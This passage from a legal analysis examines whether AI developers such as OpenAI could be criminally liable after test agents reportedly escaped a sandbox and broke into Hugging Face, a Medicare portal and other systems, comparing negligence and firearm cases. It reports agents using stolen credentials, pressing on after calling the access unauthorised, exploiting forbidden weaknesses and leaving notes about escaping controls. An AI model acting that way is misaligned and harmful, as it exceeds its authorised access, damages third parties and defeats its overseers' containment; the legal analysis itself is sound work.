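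Kent Bowen alleged that an unwanted software update, sent to his 2011 Porsche Panamera during a satellite-radio promotion in May 2020, made the car's communications unit restart almost continuously and drained the battery. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021), Porsche asked a federal court in Georgia to dismiss his claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguing in part that he had not adequately alleged that Porsche intended to access the unit. In September 2021 the judge let the claim proceed, reasoning that the Act requires only that access "not be a careless or inadvertent mistake" and that Bowen had alleged a deliberate transmission to the car. The judge dismissed Bowen's separate negligence claim.

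As in *Morris*, the alleged access was deliberate and the damage was not, so the case does not support a claim against a developer that tried to keep its agents away from outside computers. It is also a weak precedent. The judge had to assume that Bowen's allegations were true, and Porsche denied that it could update the units remotely. No trial resolved the point because the parties agreed to a settlement that reimbursed owners up to $7,500 for repairs or replacements (Bloomberg Law, *Porsche Glitchy Infotainment System Deal Gets Judge's Final Nod*, 2023).

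A claimant might still use the judge's wording to argue that the access was more than a "careless or inadvertent mistake" if the company knew its agents might get out and ran them anyway. This argument would effectively replace intent with recklessness. A civil judge might let it go to trial, but a criminal court would probably reject it, since courts resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal law in favour of the accused.

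### Wilful blindness

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official who specialises in cybersecurity law, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to break into other networks. He noted there was no sign that anyone had directed the agents to do so. A prosecutor might respond that the people in charge suspected what the agents were doing and deliberately avoided confirming it.

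The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. The Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law and stressed that recklessness and negligence are not enough. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied an SEB fryer it bought in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated Pentalpha as if it knew of SEB's patent.

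The best case against OpenAI would start with the warning signs of May and June, when staff saw forbidden internet access and later let a run continue after an alert. That case would be powerful if an email showed that a manager refused to look at the logs because they might reveal an intrusion.

The argument for willful blindness is weak without an email showing that somebody chose not to look. The June responders investigated, and OpenAI repaired the server after the July outage, so it is hard to say that they avoided the facts. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, but missing a sign is at most negligence, and even ignoring one may be only recklessness. Nobody could have been blind to the intrusion into Hugging Face when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, because it had not happened yet. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody strongly suspected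 an intrusion while it was under way, chose not to check, and let the agents continue.

### Practical certainty after repeated incidents

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company whose agents escaped containment could say it did not know what they could do. She told Johnson (2026), for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that after several more escapes it is hard to deny that a further intrusion is "at a minimum knowing". Her argument is strongest against a company that keeps running the same kind of test in the same kind of sandbox after agents have repeatedly escaped from it.

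OpenAI seems to have lost control of its agents repeatedly. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control and lists earlier cases at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

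But it matters when OpenAI learned of these episodes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Unless someone noticed it earlier, the breach is no evidence of what OpenAI knew when it restarted its tests on 7 July, but it would be good evidence in a case about an intrusion in September.

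Knowing that an agent can break out is also different from being practically certain that it will. Kajunju's argument is persuasive on awareness of the risk, which recklessness requires, but knowledge is a higher standard. But a company that runs agents billions of times may be almost certain that one of them will get into a stranger's computer, even though any particular run is very unlikely to do so. A skyscraper's builder may likewise be almost certain that somebody will be hurt during construction, but we would not normally say that he injured that worker intentionally.

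Even practical certainty might not meet the CFAA's intent requirement. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the provisions on access, partly because it feared that "knowingly" would cover people who stumbled into someone else's files. A developer who is certain that its agents will break into other companies is not gaining access by accident, so a court might accept that certainty as intent. But the defence could reply that Congress chose the narrower word on purpose. The same argument would apply to wilful blindness, because it is a substitute for knowledge.

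Raj's point that hacking was "not their purpose" is therefore a complete answer only if the Act requires purpose. If knowledge is enough, what matters is how certain the company was that its agents would enter another company's systems. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI was practically certain of this in early July. Mishcon de Reya warns in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the next developer will find it harder to plead ignorance, because the attack has had worldwide attention.

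### Treating the agent's aim as the company's

The agents themselves clearly pursued access to Hugging Face. They searched for a way in, used stolen credentials and kept going after one of them generated text describing the attack as arguably unauthorised. If the law attributed their aim to OpenAI, that would supply the intent missing from the prosecutor's case.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's summer, they "would read like a criminal indictment". Federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits in the course of his work and at least partly for the company's benefit. It seems odd that a company could avoid that liability by giving the same work to software. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports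 that the legal advocacy group LASST makes a similar argument in a civil suit, asserting that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

In Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Joe Patrice cites Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that legal intent should depend on how a system functions, not on whether it has a mind. On that view, the models intended to access Hugging Face. Patrice still thinks the people at OpenAI have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible. He compares the test to a crash test in which engineers remove the brakes to learn what happens, and notes that OpenAI tried to keep the models contained.

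Raj thinks that an agent's intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies", and the law supports him. Replacing "agent" with "employee" in Ohm's experiment adds a human being with a guilty mind, whose crime a court can attribute to the company. The prosecutor has no such person when the agent is an AI. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis thinks the law should treat some corporate algorithms like employees, but courts do not do so now. Ohm's comparison is a good reason to consider changing the law, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has broken the current one.

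The programmer and blogger mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, looks for intent in AI companies' decisions. Developers choose the training material, reward some behaviour, and decide what tools and internet access a model gets. Several advertise that their models can test security, which involves breaking into systems. He adds that someone who tries to hack one computer and ends up in another still intends to hack.

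This argument has the advantage of relying on human choices, but it confuses having an ability with using it unlawfully. OpenAI certainly wanted its agents to break into the software in ExploitGym, and it was entitled to let them. Intending to attack one's own test targets is not the same as intending to access a computer without authorisation, so there is no criminal intent to transfer to the attack on Hugging Face. The argument would be much stronger if developers had knowingly rewarded escapes, but OpenAI says it discovered the faulty rewards in its training only after the attack.

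### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make a computer perform a function with intent to gain unauthorised access to a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. As in the Morris worm case, the defendant need not have a particular computer in mind. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, doubts that section 1 would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because nobody appears to have intended the access.

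Section 3, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years, comes closer. It applies to a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will impair it. "Doing" an act includes causing someone or something else to do it, which could cover launching an agent. But the person must know at the time that the act is unauthorised. An engineer who starts an agent in what she believes is a closed sandbox does not know that it will act on a stranger's computer.

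Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 for the most serious attacks. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life in the most serious cases. Recklessness about the serious damage is enough, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. If an escaped agent shut down hospitals, a developer who had foreseen that danger and unreasonably ignored it would have been reckless about the damage, but would not have committed an offence under section 3ZA without knowing that the agent's act was unauthorised.

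British law may nevertheless be slightly easier for prosecutors than the CFAA. Under sections 3 and 3ZA, they must prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised, but not that the defendant's purpose was to gain access. Arguments about practical certainty or wilful blindness would fit that requirement better than the CFAA's word "intentionally". Suppose a manager learns that her company's agents are inside a hospital's network, realises that they may crash it and tells her staff to keep them running. She would face a serious risk of conviction under section 3, and probably under the CFAA as well.

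Mishcon de Reya says the law may have a gap and asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Sections 3 and 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 narrow that gap, but they do not cover a developer who knew containment might fail but did not know it had failed.

### What the authorities have done

Five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump issued *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize using the CFAA and other criminal statutes against people who use AI to "illegally access or damage a computer", and it explicitly mentions AI agents. But an executive order cannot create a crime, and this one covers only access or damage that is already illegal, so prosecutors using the CFAA must still prove the intent it requires.

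The officials responsible for enforcement have been cautious. At a congressional hearing in September, FBI Director Kash Patel called the attacks "the new frontier", but suggested that the Bureau would concentrate on people who build models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That focus is narrower than the CFAA, which also covers someone who uses an ordinary model to break into a computer without wanting to do any damage. Patel added that the government should not punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then alters and spreads. This is sensible for misuse by others, but it does not apply to a developer whose own test escapes containment. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, promising only to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

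A Justice Department charging rule quoted by Johnson also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that under the present law he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge".

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's slow disclosure. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal almost a month after documenting the breach. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The government may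 also have referred the matter to the police, but no charge has been publicly reported.

American states have mostly used their civil powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California's suit seeks a court order, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation, none of which requires proof that OpenAI intended to hack anyone.

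By early December 2026, no criminal charge against a developer over these intrusions had become public. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to file charges, so they could still act if a damaging email or log emerged.

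## Testing for criminal negligence

If nobody at a developer intended an intrusion, a prosecutor can still bring a charge if the legislature has made it a crime to cause the kind of harm the agent did through carelessness alone. The carelessness must usually have been gross. Unless somebody was hurt or killed, most cases against a developer would fail because no such crime covers the harm, however careless the company had been.

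### The presumption of a guilty mind

American courts are reluctant to read a statute as punishing carelessness when its text doesn't mention carelessness. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a rifle that somebody had altered to fire automatically. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute specified no mental state. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically for him. The trial judge told the jury it was enough if Staples knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated, and the jury convicted him.

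The Supreme Court reversed, holding that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew what the rifle could do. The Court reasoned that criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, and that a severe penalty suggests Congress did not mean to drop that requirement.

*Elonis v. United States* (2015) dealt with negligence more directly. Anthony Elonis had posted violent lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife and others. The judge told the jury that he was guilty of making threats if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed because this instruction allowed a conviction for negligence, and Congress had not indicated that negligence was enough. The Court did not decide whether recklessness would be.

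*Staples* recognised an exception for "public welfare" offences, which regulate things like narcotics and hand grenades. Anyone who knowingly handles such things should expect strict rules, so courts may require less proof of a guilty mind. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the same reasoning applies to a model that is good at hacking and has its safeguards switched off. But courts use the exception only to interpret statutes that leave the required mental state unclear. It can't create an offence, and the CFAA already requires intentional access.

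### Death and injury

Under the Model Penal Code, anyone who causes a death through criminal negligence commits negligent homicide, a felony with a maximum sentence of five years. The offense doesn't depend on how the death was caused, so a developer could face the charge as readily as a driver or a builder.

Under the Code, negligently injuring someone is a crime only if the person uses a deadly weapon. Otherwise, the Code requires at least recklessness. Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)* defines deadly weapons broadly to include any device or instrument that, as someone uses it or intends to use it, "is known to be capable of producing death or serious bodily injury". An agent controlling a surgical robot might qualify, but one solving hacking exercises probably would not, because nobody is using it in a way known to wound people.

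### Catastrophes and "dangerous means"

Section 220.2 of the Code covers catastrophes caused by explosion, fire, flood, poison gas and similar forces, "or by any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". In ordinary English, a worm that disables machines around the world is such a means. The defence would answer that everything else on the list is physical, and that courts usually interpret general words at the end of a list in light of the examples before them. This dispute would matter a great deal if an agent only wiped records, but hardly at all if it opened the gates of a dam, since the catastrophe would then be a flood, which the section lists.

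Some states have narrowed the offence. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* includes only biological viruses in its list of means, and defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to at least ten people, or substantial damage to structures. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2024) is less restrictive about the means, but also defines the harm as injury to people and damage to buildings.

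Section 220.2 requires more than negligence. Pennsylvania's version, which FindLaw reproduces, requires at least recklessness, even for creating the risk of a catastrophe. The defendants in *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) had discharged large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld their convictions for risking a catastrophe, and it did not matter that the government had contained much of the pollution. By the same reasoning, a developer that recklessly let an agent into a water company's controls could be guilty even if the operators removed it in time to prevent a catastrophe, provided that software counts as a dangerous means.

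Criminal mischief, under Section 220.3, can be committed negligently if someone damages another person's "tangible property" while using fire, explosives or another dangerous means from the catastrophe list. A prosecutor would have to show both that software belongs on the list and that the agent damaged something tangible.

In the English case *R v Whiteley* (1991), a hacker had altered and deleted files on a network of academic computers. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for criminal damage because he had rearranged the magnetic particles on the disks, and the disks were tangible even if the damage was not. By then Parliament had passed the Computer Misuse Act, which moved most such cases out of the law of criminal damage. An American court might accept the same reasoning about tangibility, but the prosecutor would gain little because the Code treats negligent mischief as a violation,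 which can lead to a fine but is not a crime.

### Pollution

Pollution law is the main exception to the American reluctance to criminalize negligence. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes that the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act both provide criminal penalties for negligent violations.

The best-known prosecution is *United States v. Hanousek*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1999. Edward Hanousek supervised a rock-quarrying project beside an Alaskan railway, where a high-pressure oil pipeline ran within a few feet of the track. Before he took over, the contractor had covered about 300 feet of the pipeline with railway ties, sand and ballast. Under Hanousek, the only protection along the rest of the 1,000-foot work site was a movable platform for the backhoe. One evening in October 1994, when Hanousek was off duty, the operator drove the backhoe off the platform to clear fallen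 rocks and punctured the pipe. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil reached the Skagway River.

Hanousek received six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine. He argued on appeal that the jury should have had to find a gross deviation from reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit held that ordinary negligence was enough, because the Clean Water Act required only that he act "negligently", while another of its provisions uses "gross negligence". The court also found no constitutional problem, since Hanousek knew about the pipeline and the danger of puncturing it. He was convicted for his own failure to protect the pipe, not for the operator's mistake.

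The Tenth Circuit (2005) went further in *United States v. Ortiz*, ruling that a man who negligently discharged a pollutant into the Colorado River could be guilty even if he didn't know it would end up there. When Hanousek had earlier asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, the U.S. Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the Court declined. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented because he worried that the ruling against Hanousek exposed people doing ordinary industrial work to criminal punishment.

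Companies can commit these offences too. In 2012 a BP subsidiary agreed to plead guilty over the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The 14 charges included negligent discharge under the Clean Water Act and 11 counts under a statute on deaths caused by the negligence of people in charge of ships. BP admitted that its two supervisors on the rig had seen clear signs that the well was not secure and had negligently failed to act on them. The company agreed to pay $4 billion. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges against the two supervisors. One pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation, and a jury acquitted the other.

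*Hanousek* and BP's plea show that American law can punish someone who leaves a barrier incomplete or ignores signs that it is failing. But the rule applies to AI only if the agent causes a kind of harm that the law covers. Prosecutors could investigate a developer for negligent discharge if its escaped agent opened the valves at a chemical plant and the contents reached a river, but not if the agent only deleted the plant's records.

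### Harm to data or money alone

American law therefore has almost no crimes of negligence when the only harm is to data or money. One exception is the federal offence of letting national defence information be lost or stolen through gross negligence. This offence applies only to people who lawfully possessed the information, so it would not cover a developer whose agent stole it from somebody else.

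The Hugging Face intrusion involved stolen credentials, copied code and clean-up costs, so none of the negligence offences fits it. Nor do they fit some of the other intrusions that California describes. Stanciuc reports the state's claim that OpenAI's agents reached other organisations' employee records, which contained names, birth dates and addresses. That would be a serious invasion of privacy, but proof of OpenAI's carelessness alone would not make it a crime.

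Federal prosecutors also show little sign of wanting to stretch the law. Just Security quotes Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, as saying in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets but added that the law is "technology neutral".

### Applying the gross deviation test to a developer

If an agent kills someone, the developer's conduct becomes decisive. Suppose a company switches off its model's safeguards, starts 20,000 agents on hacking exercises, and relies on one package server to keep them off the internet.

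The risk must be *substantial*. If a test runs 20,000 agents, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86 per cent. That is plainly a substantial risk of escape, but negligent homicide requires a substantial risk of death. If one escape in 10,000 kills somebody, the chance of a death from the whole test is only about 1 in 5,000. The Model Penal Code sets no numerical threshold, and a jury might consider even this risk substantial if the company had no good reason to take it. Still, a developer can be almost certain to cause an intrusion and very unlikely to cause a death, and the crimes for which negligence is enough mostly concern death.

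The risk must also be *unjustifiable*. The purpose of the test may excuse the missing safeguards, but not reliance on one barrier. In the Hugging Face case, Mishcon de Reya calls the package downloads "the entire point of failure". OpenAI could perhaps have copied the necessary packages into each sandbox beforehand, or added a second barrier between the server and the internet. If either would have taken a few days' work without affecting the results, a court would have difficulty seeing why the company needed to take the risk.

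Finally, the failure to perceive the risk must be a *gross deviation* from reasonable care. The developer's best argument is that it isolated the agents and they escaped through an unknown flaw. That is a strong defence for most software, but it is weaker for a test of whether agents can find unknown flaws, because a careful tester has to allow that they might. Even so, relying on a single barrier in a first test looks more like ordinary negligence. A whole industry can be careless, but jurors would also hesitate to call the lapse gross if several leading companies had the same set-up.

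### Evidence that would change the finding

The best evidence that negligence was criminal rather than ordinary would be that the company neglected an easy precaution. For example, the team might have skipped a second barrier, required by the company's written rules, to meet a deadline. Or the company might have assigned nobody to read alerts over a weekend when thousands of agents were running. The case would be stronger still if there had been an earlier escape from the same sandbox, because failing to think about the danger a second time would be much harder to excuse.

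In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to a paper on ExploitGym that came out on 11 May 2026, two months before the intrusion. Its authors came from several universities and AI companies, including OpenAI. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's tests, but only 120 counted, because it had obtained the other 90 through weaknesses it wasn't supposed to use. This makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that a careful company could not have expected agents to stray from their assigned target. But using the wrong weakness in a test program is much less alarming than leaving the sandbox, so the paper alone would not establish a gross lapse.

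The best evidence of recklessness would be a message such as "this could get out again, but we can't delay the launch". *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the records the states demanded included notes an OpenAI agent left itself about escaping its controls. If an engineer read those notes and let the run continue, the notes would be evidence that the engineer was aware of the risk. If nobody read them, they could show only that the company should have been watching the agent.

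The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This suggests that the company understood the general danger, but recklessness requires awareness of a more specific risk. Just Security contrasts two older cases that show how much the details matter. In California, Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times before. Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

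A developer that had watched its agents escape dozens of times and changed nothing would resemble Knoller. On the public evidence, OpenAI is in a better position, because it repaired the server before restarting its tests. The decision to let the June run continue after an alert is harder to defend, and a jury could find that somebody consciously took a risk. But nothing published so far suggests the staff thought anyone might die.

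Lawfare notes that OpenAI's disclosure did not describe the event as negligence or as the result of a misconfigured sandbox. A court deciding guilt would give little weight to how a company described an event and more to what its staff did.

### Gross negligence manslaughter in England

English law also punishes carelessness that kills, but it sets a demanding test. Under *R v Adomako* (1994), a jury must find that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach caused the death, and that the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. In that case, an anaesthetist failed to notice during an eye operation that the tube carrying oxygen to his patient had come loose. An alarm sounded about four and a half minutes later. He checked other equipment and gave the patient a drug but never checked the tube connection, and the patient's heart stopped. One expert testified that a competent anaesthetist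 would have noticed the problem within 15 seconds. The House of Lords upheld the conviction.

*R v Rose* (2017) clarified what the defendant must have been able to foresee. Honey Rose, an optometrist, gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test without properly examining the back of his eyes. A proper examination would have revealed swelling caused by fluid on the brain. The boy died five months later. The Court of Appeal accepted that Rose had seriously breached her duty but quashed her conviction. A conviction requires a "serious and obvious risk of death" that a reasonable person would foresee from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by doing her job properly.

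Suppose a British company runs hacking agents behind a single barrier. One Friday evening an agent escapes, enters a hospital's network in search of computing power, and overloads the network. Doctors cannot open patients' records for nine hours, and a woman dies after receiving a drug she is allergic to.

If the company had seen no earlier sign of an escape, a manslaughter charge would almost certainly fail. A thoughtful engineer might have imagined such a death, but it was not an obvious risk.

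Suppose an alert told the engineer on duty that an agent had reached the internet, and she went home without checking where it had gone. Five minutes with the logs would have shown her the hospital's name. She was very careless, but *Rose* would probably protect her, because she would have learned of the danger to life only by looking. An American prosecutor would have a slightly better case under the Model Penal Code, which also considers the circumstances known to the defendant but has no firm rule excluding what an easy check would have revealed. The prosecutor could argue that news of an escaped hacking agent should have made her think of hospitals. This argument is not very strong, because most intrusions kill nobody.

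If she did read the logs, saw the hospital's name and left the agent running until Monday, she could be convicted in either country, because the danger to patients would be obvious from what she knew. American prosecutors would probably charge her with reckless manslaughter instead of negligent homicide.

Prosecutors would still have to prove that the outage caused the death. In 2020 a ransomware attack disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. German prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but closed that part of the case because they concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

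The company itself could face a charge under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 if the way its senior managers organised the test played a substantial part in a gross breach of duty. Whether a breach is gross depends on how far the company fell below what could reasonably be expected. The Act does not repeat the *Rose* test, so it might fit a company that had nobody checking alerts. But it too applies only when someone dies, so neither manslaughter charge would be available if the hospital lost millions of pounds but every patient survived.

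### Whether negligence deserves punishment

Some legal scholars think that no one should be punished for negligence, however gross. The English lawyer J. W. C. Turner argued that a person who never thinks of a risk has a blank mind about it, and so cannot have a guilty one. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan similarly argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that someone who is unaware of a danger has, at that moment, no reason to stop and think about it, so she does not choose to do anything wrong.

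The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in a 1961 essay that people can be at fault for failing to think. He would ask whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, and whether the accused could have taken them, given his mental and physical abilities. If he had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care, punishing him is not unfair. Hart gave the example of a workman who throws slates off a roof into a busy street. Failing to look down first is gross negligence, because looking is so easy. Failing to shout a warning is less gross, and failing to put up a notice is less gross still.

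Reading an alert that has already arrived takes little effort, much like looking down from the roof. Building a second barrier takes more, and even a careful developer may be unable to find an unknown flaw in another company's server. Hart's approach therefore gives clearer support for punishing a company that ignores its alerts than for punishing one whose sandbox had a flaw it could not have found.

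Turner's objection is persuasive for an exhausted engineer who misses one alert among hundreds. Hart might excuse her too, because she had no fair opportunity to do better. The objection is less persuasive for her employer, because a company doesn't have one mind that can go blank. Its managers decide how many agents to run, how many people will watch them and whether anyone works at weekends. Those managers may never have thought about the danger either, so the same objection could be made on their behalf. But they had time to think and could ask for expert advice, and considering such risks was part of their job.

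The threat of punishment may also be useful because, as the Model Penal Code's commentary argues, it gives people an additional motive to take care before they act. A company planning a test can respond to that motive more easily than someone whose attention briefly wanders.

Under *Rose*, a company's staff are less likely to be convicted of manslaughter if they never open the logs than if they open them and hesitate. This may be acceptable when it protects an individual from conviction for a crime that carries a possible life sentence. It is harder to accept for a company, which would face a fine and had every opportunity to read the logs.

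## The comparison with careless handling of a firearm

American legislatures have made few kinds of carelessness a crime, but some have criminalized carelessness with guns. Careless shooting is therefore an obvious comparison for anyone who thinks a developer should be held responsible for an AI agent that escapes.

Everybody knows that a gun can kill, and the precautions are old and simple: treating every gun as loaded, checking the ammunition, pointing the gun away from people and locking it up afterwards. Suppose a man skips them and shoots his neighbour while cleaning a rifle. He may be telling the truth when he says he did not mean it to go off. That would be an answer to a charge of murder, but not to one of carelessness, which does not require intent.

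The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI company that knows its model can break into computers, switches off the safeguards, sets the model to work on hacking exercises and does not properly check the sandbox. If the model then gets into a stranger's systems, the fact that nobody at the company told it to do so does not excuse the company.

### Michigan's careless shooting offences

Section 752.861 of the Michigan Legislature's *Careless, Reckless, or Negligent Use of Firearms* (1952) applies to anyone who, through "carelessness, recklessness or negligence", causes or allows a gun under his immediate control to go off and kill or injure somebody. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 752.862 applies the same standard to property damage, with up to a year in jail if the damage exceeds $50. Both sections exclude wilful or wanton shooting. In 1955 the legislature added an offence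 of reckless or heedless handling of a gun, which applies even if nobody gets hurt.

So the man who sends a bullet through the wall while cleaning his rifle faces one charge if it hits his neighbour's leg and another if it hits her television. Neither section's text requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, and because of the word "allow", a prosecutor need not prove that the defendant pulled the trigger.

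The property offence is unusual. A hunter whose careless shot breaks a $60 window commits a crime in Michigan, whereas a company whose escaped agent costs a stranger $1 million in clean-up probably does not, if a prosecutor can prove only carelessness. The difference may be hard to justify, but a court cannot create an equivalent offence by treating software as a firearm. The comparison can still help a jury judge how careless a developer was, or help persuade a legislature to act.

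### The *Rust* shooting

In October 2021 the actor Alec Baldwin was rehearsing a scene for the western *Rust* in New Mexico with a revolver that should have held only dummy rounds. The gun fired a live round, which killed the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and wounded the director, Joel Souza. Hannah Gutierrez-Reed, the film's armourer, was in charge of guns and ammunition. According to Court TV's *Hannah Gutierrez’s conviction upheld in fatal ‘Rust’ set shooting*, prosecutors blamed her for unwittingly bringing live ammunition onto the set and for failing to follow basic safety protocols. A jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in March 2024, and the judge gave her the maximum sentence of 18 months.

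Nobody suggested that Gutierrez-Reed wanted Hutchins to die. But New Mexico excuses an accidental killing only if the person was doing something lawful and was not criminally negligent, as the New Mexico Court of Appeals (2019) explained in a case about a knife. Loading a revolver for a film is lawful, so Gutierrez-Reed's guilt depended on whether she was criminally negligent in doing it.

NMOneSource's *Involuntary manslaughter; essential elements* reproduces the standard jury instruction for all involuntary manslaughter cases in New Mexico. It requires that the defendant "should have known of the danger" and acted with "a willful disregard for the safety of others". The first phrase describes negligence, but the second is closer to recklessness. Another standard instruction, in Law of Self Defense's *NM 14-133. “Negligence” and “recklessness”; defined*, gives negligence and recklessness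 the same definition, which also requires wilful disregard. New Mexico therefore requires a higher degree of fault for manslaughter than Michigan does for careless shooting. An engineer who overlooks a flaw in a sandbox has not wilfully disregarded anyone's safety, but one who knowingly skips a required check might have.

The State of New Mexico (2024) proposed trial instructions that described Gutierrez-Reed's conduct in several alternative ways, including loading live ammunition and failing to check adequately what she loaded. Under that wording, a poor check was enough by itself. The prosecutors also proposed a lesser charge, negligent use of a deadly weapon, which would not require proof of wilful disregard or that she caused the death.

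Gutierrez-Reed's lawyer blamed Baldwin's handling of the gun and argued that the production had rushed her and given her too few resources. The prosecutors' proposed instructions addressed the argument about Baldwin by explaining that a death can have more than one significant cause, and that another person's negligence would clear her only if it was the sole significant cause or broke the foreseeable chain of events. ABA Journal's *'Rust' armorer sentenced to 18 months in prison for fatal shooting* quotes the judge, Mary Marlowe Sommer, as telling Gutierrez-Reed that she "stood between a safe weapon and a weapon that could kill someone". Sommer also said that Gutierrez-Reed had known serious harm was reasonably likely. The case therefore supports punishing a developer who never noticed a danger less than it first appears to.

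Prosecutors charged Baldwin with involuntary manslaughter too. He said he had pulled back the hammer but not the trigger, but a forensic expert concluded that the gun could not have fired without pressure on the trigger. Sommer ended his trial in July 2024 because police and prosecutors had withheld evidence from the defence, as Court TV reports, so no jury decided whether he was at fault.

A verdict might have helped show how far someone using a dangerous thing may rely on the specialist who prepared it. An executive who restarts a test because her engineers say the server is safe is in a similar position to an actor who takes a gun from the crew. But her excuse is weaker than his if she runs the company and could have ordered another check.

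### The Crumbley prosecutions

Nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face. In that respect, OpenAI may be more like a gun owner who lets somebody else get hold of the gun.

On 26 November 2021 James Crumbley bought a pistol at a Michigan gun shop with his 15-year-old son, Ethan, beside him. The next day Ethan's mother, Jennifer Crumbley, took him to a shooting range and described the gun on Instagram as his Christmas present. Earlier that year, in the spring, Ethan had sent her messages about a demon throwing bowls in the kitchen. He had told a friend that his parents had refused his request for medical help. His mother texted him, "You have to learn not to get caught," after a teacher caught him looking at ammunition on his phone.

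On the morning of 30 November another teacher found a drawing Ethan had made of a pistol and a bleeding body, with the words "The thoughts won't stop Help me". The school counsellor, Shawn Hopkins, called in his parents and urged them to get him help that day. Jennifer said they had to go back to work, and they left him at school without mentioning the gun, which was in his backpack. About two hours later he killed four students. Police found the family's gun locks still in their packaging.

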